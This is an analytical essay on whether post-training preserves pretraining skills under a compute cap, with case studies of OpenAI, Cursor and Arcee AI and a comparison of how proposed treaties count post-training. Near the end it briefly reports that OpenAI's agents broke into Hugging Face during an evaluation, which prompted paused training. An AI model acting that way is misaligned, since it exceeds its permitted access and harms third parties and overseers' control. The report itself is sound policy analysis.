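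| 10. Predicting a large run from small ones | Not | Partly | Reinforcement-learning teams can fit curves to success rates, but mostly to predict the rest of the same run. |
| 11. Choosing hyperparameters for an untried scale | Not | Partly | The model stays the same size, though reinforcement learning can reach new batch sizes and run lengths. |
| 12. Keeping training stable from random initialisation | Not | Not | Both start from weights that are already stable. |

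Reinforcement learning scores best on keeping a large system running (3, 5, 7 and 8) and worst on the decisions made before a run and on the first weeks of the run. Fine-tuning doesn't score "fully" on any skill, so a company that only fine-tuned would keep little beyond familiarity with the code.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Finding slow chips could be rated "fully" for a laboratory with an unusually large trainer. A team that freezes the router during reinforcement learning gets less practice with experts than one that has to keep the router stable while it learns, though neither has to deal with randomly initialized experts.

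### What post-training leaves out

The neglected skills matter. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, most research compute spending went to work other than final training runs, including the experiments used to decide what to run.

Meta, Hugging Face and Ai2 have published detailed recipes that record part of what they learned, and a laboratory's private records are presumably better. Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough check of how far such records can replace hands-on experience. If they can, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked, and final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as this predicts, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have had other help, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude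 to train on. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Even with a complete recipe for the old model, a team planning a run ten times larger, on new chips and with new data, would have to redo many of the experiments.

How quickly a team could relearn the rest depends on whether it has kept doing small pretraining runs, which many caps would allow. SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what a cap of 10^24 would permit. A team that trained a model like this every few months would keep choosing data, fitting loss curves and training from random weights. It might also run into a bug like the one that made the SmolLM3 team start again. But it couldn't check whether its predictions held at a hundred times the compute.

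This keeps the conclusion but weakens the argument for it, because small pretraining runs would be preserving these skills, with little help from post-training. A government that wanted pretraining skills to fade would then also have to restrict small runs, which are much harder to detect.

### Who does the work

Developers publish little about how they divide work among their staff. Reflection AI uses one training program for everything, which suggests that at least some of its engineers work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This is probably normal in a small company. A larger laboratory can afford specialists, some of whom may have no obvious role in post-training.

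Much of the work in reinforcement learning also has little to do with computing clusters. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that build environments for AI developers. Some hire programmers to copy the interfaces of well-known websites, at about $20,000 per site, so that models can practise using them. Finance professionals, doctors and lawyers write tasks in their fields and explain how to grade them. Laboratory staff have to buy and check all this, but a pretraining engineer who moved into that job would need to learn different skills.

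Data specialists' pretraining skills are a closer match for post-training work, though not a very close one. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 open-source projects. Its pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every such test passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing else. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the starting number. Filtering on this scale is familiar to someone who has prepared pretraining data, but deciding which web pages a model should read is a different task, and no test can settle it.

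People whose speciality goes unused tend to leave. If a pretraining team of ten lost a fifth of its remaining members each year, about five would be left after three years. The laboratory could hire replacements, but they would never have seen a large pretraining run and would have no current one to learn from. Post-training could make them good at operating the trainer, but they would depend on the five veterans for the other pretraining skills.

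A laboratory that anticipated this could prevent most of it by paying the specialists to stay, rotating them through the trainer team and having them teach newcomers from the archived runs. Ten salaries, even very large ones, are a small expense for a company that operates ten thousand chips. Management therefore largely decides whether the same people do both kinds of work, and a laboratory that expects the cap to end has good reason to ensure that they do.

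### Two teams after three years

Imagine two teams on the day a cap takes effect. They have equally good staff and the same code, and each has a retained frontier model and a cluster of 16,384 chips. One team, the idle team, stops all training. Its chips serve the model to customers, and its engineers move to other projects in the same company. The other team does only reinforcement learning on its retained model. The cap ends after three years, and both teams must pretrain a new model on a new generation of chips, using ten times the compute of the old model. By then, they have lost the same number of people, and neither has done any small pretraining runs.

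The idle team would first lose time on its software. Its training code has not run for three years, and the chips, drivers and libraries have changed since then. Some of the people who understood the code have left, and the rest have been doing other work. The reinforcement-learning team has kept its trainer up to date because it needed it every day. But that trainer has never run on the whole cluster as one job, so the team would still meet problems that appear only at full size. The reinforcement-learning team might lose weeks on software, while the idle team would probably lose months.

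The two teams would start nearly level on data. Neither has chosen pretraining text for three years, and both would have to decide how to treat the additional model-written text that has appeared on the web since then. The reinforcement-learning team has a large store of rollouts. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers feed such records back into later mid-training, so the rollouts would help towards the end of the run, but they wouldn't supply the trillions of tokens needed before that.

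Both teams would then have to train a series of small models, fit new loss curves and choose the settings for the large run. The reinforcement-learning team might finish these experiments faster, because it is used to planning experiments and has a cluster ready. But it has no recent experience of what a good pretraining experiment looks like. OpenAI started preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before training, with people who had never been made to stop pretraining, so neither team is likely to need much less time.

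Once the large run begins, the reinforcement-learning team would recover from failures more quickly. Suppose both teams save checkpoints every 30 minutes and are interrupted every 3.1 hours, but the reinforcement-learning team restarts in 10 minutes and the idle team in 40. The reinforcement-learning team would lose 13% of its time and the idle team 30%, so a run that takes the reinforcement-learning team 54 days would take the idle team about 66. The idle team would presumably improve after the first few dozen failures, so the gap would be less than 12 days.

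A mistake in planning would waste much more time. If a team discovers halfway through a 54-day run that a bug or a badly chosen learning rate has spoiled the model, it has lost 27 days and must start again. Three years of reinforcement learning would make the team better at tracking down the bug, but would help very little with choosing the learning rate. During the run itself, this practice mainly protects against losing minutes, and is much less protection against losing weeks.

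The reinforcement-learning team would also have an advantage at the end, because a newly pretrained model needs post-training before it is very useful, and the idle team would have three years of new methods to catch up on. This could affect breakout time as much as the pretraining itself.

The reinforcement-learning team would almost certainly finish first. Most of its lead would come from having working software, people who know the cluster, and the post-training stage at the end. A third team that had spent the three years on small pretraining runs might well produce a good plan for the new model sooner, but then lose time carrying it out on 16,384 chips.

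### If coding agents do the engineering

All this assumes that people do the work. Developers now give much of their engineering to coding agents, models that can run programs, read the results and try again. If the agents are good enough, it may hardly matter whether the engineers stay in practice.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In one example that is close to pretraining work, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would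 normally have taken two to three days.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Results on a small model don't show that Claude could do as well on a training job spread over thousands of chips.

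In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a wider measure, by which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. The measure therefore relies on Claude models to assess Claude's work, using evidence that outsiders cannot see.

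*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the software that controlled them. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this before the test, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

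The research was poor, and the original authors firmly rejected both papers. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Repeating the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures.

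The agents did well at debugging and keeping experiments running, which are close to the skills in the table that reinforcement learning already exercises. They did badly at deciding how much evidence is enough, a skill that is central to planning a large run and that reinforcement learning exercises least. Someone who abandons a training method after one small test may discard the one that would have worked best at full size. If the pattern holds, agents make post-training less valuable as practice, because they can do much of the work that would have preserved people's skills, and they don't fill the gaps that post-training leaves.

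This conclusion may not hold. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The experiments used hundreds of chip-hours on a few chips, so they don't show what agents can do on a large cluster. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work, in which developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Planning a pretraining run involves a good deal of this incremental work.

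Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked models what they would do next, without showing them the outcome. A separate Claude model rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic notes that it chose moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the test doesn't compare people and models fairly, and the change between models is more informative.

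Scale remains a weak point for agents. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Much of a pretraining engineer's job is judging whether a small-scale result will hold at full scale.

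The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing AI use at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR also found that people were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It would help to know which contributions those are, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses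 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, partly to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Agents also weaken the claim that post-training keeps people in practice. One Anthropic employee wrote that it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". If an agent finds the bug, restarts the job and rewrites the slow code, the engineer is practising supervision. That may be the skill a future pretraining run needs, so long as the same agents are still available. If an agreement required the parties to destroy their strongest models, as *AI breakout time* recommends, a team could finish three years of post-training with no agents and with engineers who had not debugged a cluster by hand for most of that time.

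## What companies that mainly post-train have shown

No laboratory has spent years under a cap on pretraining compute, but a few companies have concentrated on post-training and then attempted a large pretraining run. Their histories provide some evidence from real teams on whether post-training skills carry over to pretraining, but the evidence is weak because much else changed at the same time.

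### OpenAI's return to pretraining

OpenAI comes closest to a laboratory under a cap, because it had pretrained frontier models before it turned to reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's base, and that OpenAI had pretraining problems but had fixed them by January 2026. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article, that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model that it then deployed broadly.

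The wording is careful because OpenAI had not stopped pretraining; it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at the model OpenAI meant to call GPT-5. If Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI then went back to the older base for its flagship models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* counts GPT-4.5 as a new base, while SemiAnalysis does not count it as a success. Both accounts imply that OpenAI released no flagship on a newer base for 14 months after GPT-4.5.

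Other reporting also suggests that something had gone wrong. In late 2025, The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* said that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. The Decoder, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that a model codenamed Shallotpeat was meant to fix bugs in the pretraining process. These accounts come from analysts and unnamed sources, and they don't describe the bugs, which could have been in the data, the code or the choice of settings.

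OpenAI seems to have recovered quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that Altman told employees in the spring of 2026 that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. If Spud contained the fixes, OpenAI had a new base model within about five months of when the trouble was first reported, though its engineers may have known about the bugs for much longer. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining issues and was working on a much larger model.

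If GPT-4.5 was the first disappointment, OpenAI's pretraining problems began while its team was in full practice, so the staff's work on reinforcement learning doesn't explain how they started. OpenAI also kept pretraining smaller models, so its engineers went without practice for less than the 14 months between new flagship base models. It reported that the training run for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours, about 80% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

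OpenAI may also have chosen to wait. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to post-train a larger model while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Or the company may have lacked the chips for a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, who said people were declaring pretraining over before the new data centres had been built. Either explanation could account for much of the delay without any loss of skill, though bugs remain possible.

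Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google, by contrast, spent little compute on post-training. Its pretraining went well enough in late 2025 that Gemini 3 alarmed Altman. This would fit the idea that teams stay good at pretraining by doing it, rather than by post-training. But Google also had its own chips and data, which could explain its success. And by mid-2026, SemiAnalysis judged that Google's models had fallen far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

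The OpenAI case is therefore some evidence that even very large-scale post-training doesn't guarantee that pretraining will go smoothly. It is slightly better evidence that a company with experienced staff and plenty of chips can recover within months.

### Cursor's path to a model of its own

Cursor moved in the opposite direction, starting with reinforcement learning on other developers' models and doing more of the training itself with each version. The table shows scores on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.

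| Model | Release | Starting point | Cursor's training | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Late 2025 | An open model | Reinforcement learning | 38.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Same as Composer 1 | About 20 times as much reinforcement learning | 44.2% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning | 61.3% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Further training, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks | 63.2%, on a later version of the test |

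When Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold, its model's score rose by about 6 points. The next version scored another 17 points higher, but Cursor had also changed the base model and added continued pretraining, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. The new base model, Kimi K2.5, scored only 36.0% before Cursor trained it.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes work that overlaps considerably with pretraining. The team chose a large data mixture dominated by code and did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter stage at 256,000. Before this training, it gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss later earned higher rewards. This is a simple case of predicting a large run from small ones, a skill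 that teams practice only partly when they do reinforcement learning alone. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

Cursor's engineers also learned about low-precision arithmetic by running reinforcement learning. They stored some values in a 4-bit format, which needs a scale factor to stretch its few possible values over the right range. The standard version shares one factor across data from many tokens, so the rounding of one token depended on which others were in the batch. Reinforcement learning diverged until the engineers gave each token its own factor. Separately, a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. Both findings would help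 a team planning to pretrain in 4 bits.

Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts for Cursor, as Moonshot AI noted in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. This left Cursor's own engineers with the trainer, the part of the system that most resembles a pretraining job, which probably made their experience more relevant to pretraining.

The first real test began in spring 2026, when Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Cursor said it had wanted to push training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". In May, it said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the renamed AI division, using ten times as much total compute. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the model was comparable in size to Opus and GPT and that SpaceX had recently acquired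 Cursor. By 8 July the launch was imminent, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026).

Cursor had thus joined a frontier-sized pretraining run less than a year after it began training its own models. But its partner owned the cluster and had already pretrained several generations of Grok, so the run could have gone well even if Cursor had contributed only data and post-training. The case is better evidence about Cursor's motives than about its ability to pretrain, because no rule stopped it from pretraining and it named chips as the obstacle.

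### Arcee AI and Prime Intellect

Arcee AI is a small company in San Francisco that used to fine-tune other developers' models. In mid-2025 it decided to train its own from scratch, according to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* describes two models released in December, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, followed by Trinity Large, with 400 billion.

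Trinity Large has about 13 billion active parameters and, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little under half the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The run took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Neurohive attributes the full $20 million cost to this run, but Lockwood reports that it covered four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage.

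In Arcee's first few runs, the experts collapsed. The difficulty was keeping a mixture-of-experts model stable while it learned from random weights, which fine-tuning gives no practice in. VentureBeat attributes the difficulty to the design, in which each token uses only 4 of 256 experts. Arcee's engineers then used a new method of balancing the load between experts, and the loss in the final run fell without spikes. The early failures fit the idea that post-training doesn't build this skill, but they don't prove it, since DeepSeek has pretrained several large models and still had trouble stabilising V4.

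Arcee also had a lot of help, so its staff did not have to choose trillions of tokens unaided, build a training system or run a cluster. DatologyAI selected the data, and Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, provided the cluster. The training software was torchtitan, an open-source library. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026) lists practical problems, such as being the first to use a new cluster and losing 10% of the training speed after a PyTorch upgrade.

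In 2024, before making either of its reinforcement-learning models, Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over several continents. It later used 512 chips for INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, and then supported Trinity Large's pretraining run on 2,048. Because the company had already pretrained a model, its work on Trinity Large can't show that reinforcement learning prepared anyone for pretraining.

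Arcee's run was also much easier to keep going than Llama 3's. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, it would have had about one interruption a day. The new cluster may well have been less reliable, but Arcee's success is weak evidence that the same people could have managed eight times as many chips.

### Other explanations

These companies could all hire people who had pretrained models elsewhere. One or two such people can make a large difference, because they recognise problems that would take a newcomer weeks to diagnose. A fair comparison would require knowing who made the important decisions in each run and what they had worked on before. Without that information, a successful run may be evidence only that the company recruited well.

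Newcomers also benefit from published recipes, which make a company's first run more like repeating an old one than attempting something new.

Counting the successes of smaller companies would also make the switch to pretraining look easier than it is, because of a selection effect. A company usually announces a new base model once it has one that works. If a post-training company's pretraining run failed, it could return to fine-tuning someone else's model, and outsiders might never hear about it. OpenAI's trouble became public partly because so many people were watching.

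A worldwide cap would remove much of the help that these companies had. Cursor and Arcee AI could each find a partner with a working system and recent experience because others were still pretraining. After three years of a cap that everyone obeyed, nobody could hire an engineer who had just worked on a frontier pretraining run or read a new report about one. But a laboratory like OpenAI would start with its own veterans, code and records, which Arcee lacked. It's hard to say whether that advantage would outweigh the loss of outside help.

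### A better test

A large developer could test the question directly by forming teams with similar experience and randomly assigning them to a year of reinforcement learning, small pretraining runs or unrelated engineering. Every team would then plan and carry out the same new pretraining run, with the same chips, data, coding agents and budget, and no new hires. The developer could compare the teams' preparation time, the gap between predicted and actual loss, the share of time lost to failures, and the number of restarts caused by planning mistakes.

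At the prices used earlier, a small final run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $160,000 to $374,000, so ten teams could each do one for under $4 million, not counting salaries. But such a run would hardly test the skills that depend on scale, because on 16,384 H100s at 40% utilisation it would finish in a little over four hours, with perhaps one interruption. A full week on the same cluster would bring about 54 interruptions and cost around $5.5 million in chip time. It would also use 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 would make it illegal, and a developer would have to run it before the cap took effect.

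Few companies would agree to take good engineers off pretraining at random, but they could more easily give an independent reviewer access to existing records. OpenAI's would be the most useful, because they presumably show when each pretraining bug entered the code or data, who found it, and what that person had been working on. If most of the bugs date from before the company turned to reinforcement learning, loss of practice is a poor explanation for them. It is a much better explanation if the bugs appeared after experienced staff had moved to other work, and people who still did pretraining found them quickly.

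## Three ways a cap can count post-training

Without a cap, Cursor, Arcee AI and OpenAI could do as much post-training as they could afford. Under a cap, the same laboratory might be allowed years of large reinforcement-learning runs, little more than a day, or none, depending on how the rules count them.

Suppose a laboratory has a retained model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and learned from 50 trillion tokens in pretraining. By the standard estimate, that took 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The laboratory also has 10,000 H100s, on which its reinforcement learning reaches 10% utilisation. A run of 10^23 FLOP would then occupy the whole cluster for just over a day:

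10^23 / (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1) ≈ 101,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about 117 days.

### Counting pretraining only

The example model finished pretraining before the cap took effect, so under a pretraining-only cap its owner could post-train it without limit. The cluster would need just under a year of reinforcement learning to match the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used in pretraining.

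One reason to count this way is that FLOP are a better guide to capability in pretraining than elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the relation between FLOP and capability as fairly well studied for pretraining, but uncertain for post-training and for the compute a model uses to answer questions. Inspectors can also notice very large runs more easily than small ones. Developers would probably resist this kind of cap less, because they could keep repairing their models and adapting them for customers.

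The main objection to a pretraining-only cap is that capability could keep rising. If Kourabi and Patel are right that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months, such a cap would have done little to slow the company then. Developers would also have an incentive to stretch the definition of post-training. At 40% utilisation, the laboratory could train its old model on another 50 trillion tokens in 88 days. Unless the rules counted that as pretraining, it could legally do a frontier-sized run that differed from the original mainly in its starting weights.

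No published proposal seems to count this way. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them set compute thresholds, none of which covers pretraining alone. The closest real example is Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run.

### A separate limit in the MIRI draft

Only the MIRI draft sets a separate FLOP limit for post-training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training run after pretraining, and it also includes any training of an AI created before the agreement. A laboratory therefore couldn't count further training of an old model as pretraining, even if it used trillions of new tokens.

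The limits depend on the size of the run and on whether the model is new.

| Compute used in the run | Pretraining a new model | Any training of a retained model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The table leaves out the post-training of new models, on which the draft is ambiguous. Read literally, the draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP applies to every model, but according to the commentary, the ban is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Under that reading, a developer could pretrain a small new model and then give it up to ten times as much reinforcement learning in one run as it could give a model from before the agreement.

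Developers would have to count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so they couldn't fit more training into the allowance by using low-precision arithmetic. An 8-bit run might finish sooner, but it would use just as much of the allowance.

The draft is less clear about whether rollouts count. Generating an answer does not change parameters, but it is part of a process that does, so the broad definition of a training run probably includes it. On that reading, the laboratory could use 10^23 FLOP to generate and train on 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. If only the updates counted, it could train on 16.7 million such answers.

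A separate limit is useful because many large models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Authorities couldn't recall those with public weights, but substantially changing such a model takes many more chips than using it, and the draft would put large groups of chips under inspection.

The numbers are guesses, as the people who proposed them acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, so it recommends keeping AI capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution. A cap of 10^24 FLOP probably keeps new models below that frontier for now. But a retained model may already be at the frontier, and any improvement from post-training would push it further.

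A limit of 10^23 FLOP is far below the compute of pretraining but may still permit a large gain in capability. At 10% utilisation, it amounts to 281,000 H100-hours, almost twice what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together. The gap may be even larger in FLOP. If the low estimate of 5 × 10^21 FLOP for R1-Zero is right, it used a twentieth of the limit, and the draft would have let DeepSeek turn V3 into a reasoning model without anyone's approval.

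### What approval would mean for engineers

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a laboratory planning a run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would first have to show the agreement's technical authority all its code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. During training, the authority could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

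Under the draft, engineers could change a run in progress only in small ways that the authority had approved beforehand. This would seriously constrain how they work. Reflection AI changed Beam's task mix five times during reinforcement learning, and ByteDance's engineers kept rewriting their code to make it faster. A team would have to foresee such changes. An unexpected bug could mean stopping to ask for permission, so engineers would get less experience of solving problems during an expensive run.

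Monitored runs would also be limited to methods on an approved list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says methods that existed before the agreement would be acceptable, but later inventions would count as evidence of forbidden research. The draft's broad definition of frontier methods includes optimisers, data curation and ways of dividing a model among chips. A team that found a better fix for training-inference mismatch couldn't use it in a monitored run unless the authority added it to the list.

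Other parts of the draft could slow or speed the loss of skills. It restricts research on faster AI chips, so a team returning to pretraining after three years might find much the same hardware and have less old code to repair. But the draft also forbids countries to assist prohibited research, and it lists teaching as an example of assistance. If the authority decided that this ban covered methods for frontier pretraining, experienced engineers could no longer lawfully teach them to newcomers.

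A laboratory couldn't be sure of keeping its allowance, either, because the head of the technical authority could change the thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the agreement's council, both accepted it.

### Adding all training together

Anthony Aguirre's proposal, one of the eight in the survey, sets a cumulative cap. A fine-tuned model's total is the original model's compute plus the compute used to fine-tune it and prepare the fine-tuning data. Rejected trial runs don't count towards the total of the version the developer keeps, so the developer could experiment without using up its allowance, as long as each trial stayed below the cap.

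*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could do the counting. A secure processor next to each AI chip would record how much computation had gone into a result, such as a set of gradients or part of the weights. It would attach that record as a digital receipt when passing the result to another chip. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the computation recorded. If the total was about to exceed the cap, the hardware could stop the run.

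The hardware doesn't exist yet, and developing it would take several years. Retained models also have no receipts for their pretraining, so an authority would have to start each model's count from a declared figure. The developer would have a reason to understate that figure, and for many models the only check is a rough public estimate.

A cumulative cap is attractive because it needs no boundary between pretraining and post-training. A developer gains nothing by relabeling one as the other, and can divide its allowance between them as it likes. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, it could use half to pretrain a small new model and half for reinforcement learning.

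Whether a cumulative cap leaves room to post-train a retained model depends on the level of the cap. The example model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, which is already 30 times a cap of 10^24 and three times a cap of 10^25. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27, it would have 9.7 × 10^26 left, enough to run reinforcement learning on the laboratory's 10,000 chips for 31 years. Even 100,000 chips would need about three years to use it up. A cumulative cap at that level would hardly restrict the laboratory more than a pretraining-only cap, at least at first.

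A low cumulative cap could include an exemption for old models, but the details of the exemption would then matter more than the cap:

- **Use without training.** The laboratory could serve the model to customers but never change its weights.
- **A count that restarts at zero.** Only training after the agreement would count. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory could do about 12 days of reinforcement learning on its full cluster over the model's whole remaining life.
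- **A full exemption.** The laboratory could post-train the model without limit, as it could under a pretraining-only cap.

### The proposals side by side

The table gives the thresholds from Koopmanschap and Barten's survey for the four proposals that set any. The last column adds how each proposal would treat post-training. The fourth proposal is by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above | Treatment of post-training |
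|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Part of the total, if receipts do the counting |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Part of the total |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |

The strict limit attributed to the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than it looks. The proposal mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and emphasises that experts would need to revise any limit as algorithms improve. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both the proposal and the survey, so the survey's reading deserves some weight.

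The prohibited levels differ by a factor of 1,000, which affects the laboratory at least as much as the method of counting does. Aguirre's and the MIRI draft's limits on total compute would treat the example model in opposite ways even with the same accounting.

Miotti and colleagues also propose a strict limit on processing speed, which the survey gives as 10^19 FLOP per second. This equals the combined peak speed of about 10,100 H100s. If the limit applied to whole clusters, the example laboratory would be just under it, but nobody could practise on a cluster as large as the 16,384-chip one Meta used for Llama 3. Such a limit would gradually erode the skills that depend on very large clusters, even if the FLOP allowance were generous.

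### Rules based on the kind of training

Miotti and colleagues propose a licence for modified models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a developer would need one for a modification that increases the model's capability. Because this requirement doesn't depend on FLOP, it would cover a powerful improvement that uses too little compute to exceed a compute limit, and it could exempt safety fixes.

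This approach is difficult because someone has to judge what a modification will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers compute limits to capability limits because developers learn what an AI can do only after training it, when it may be too late. The objection is strongest for a new frontier model. With a retained model, inspectors already know the starting point, so they could test it at intervals and stop the run if its scores rose. They could still miss an ability that their tests didn't measure.

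When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, they also chose what to pause by the kind of training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run remained on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Neither company set a compute total for the work it stopped or the work that could continue.

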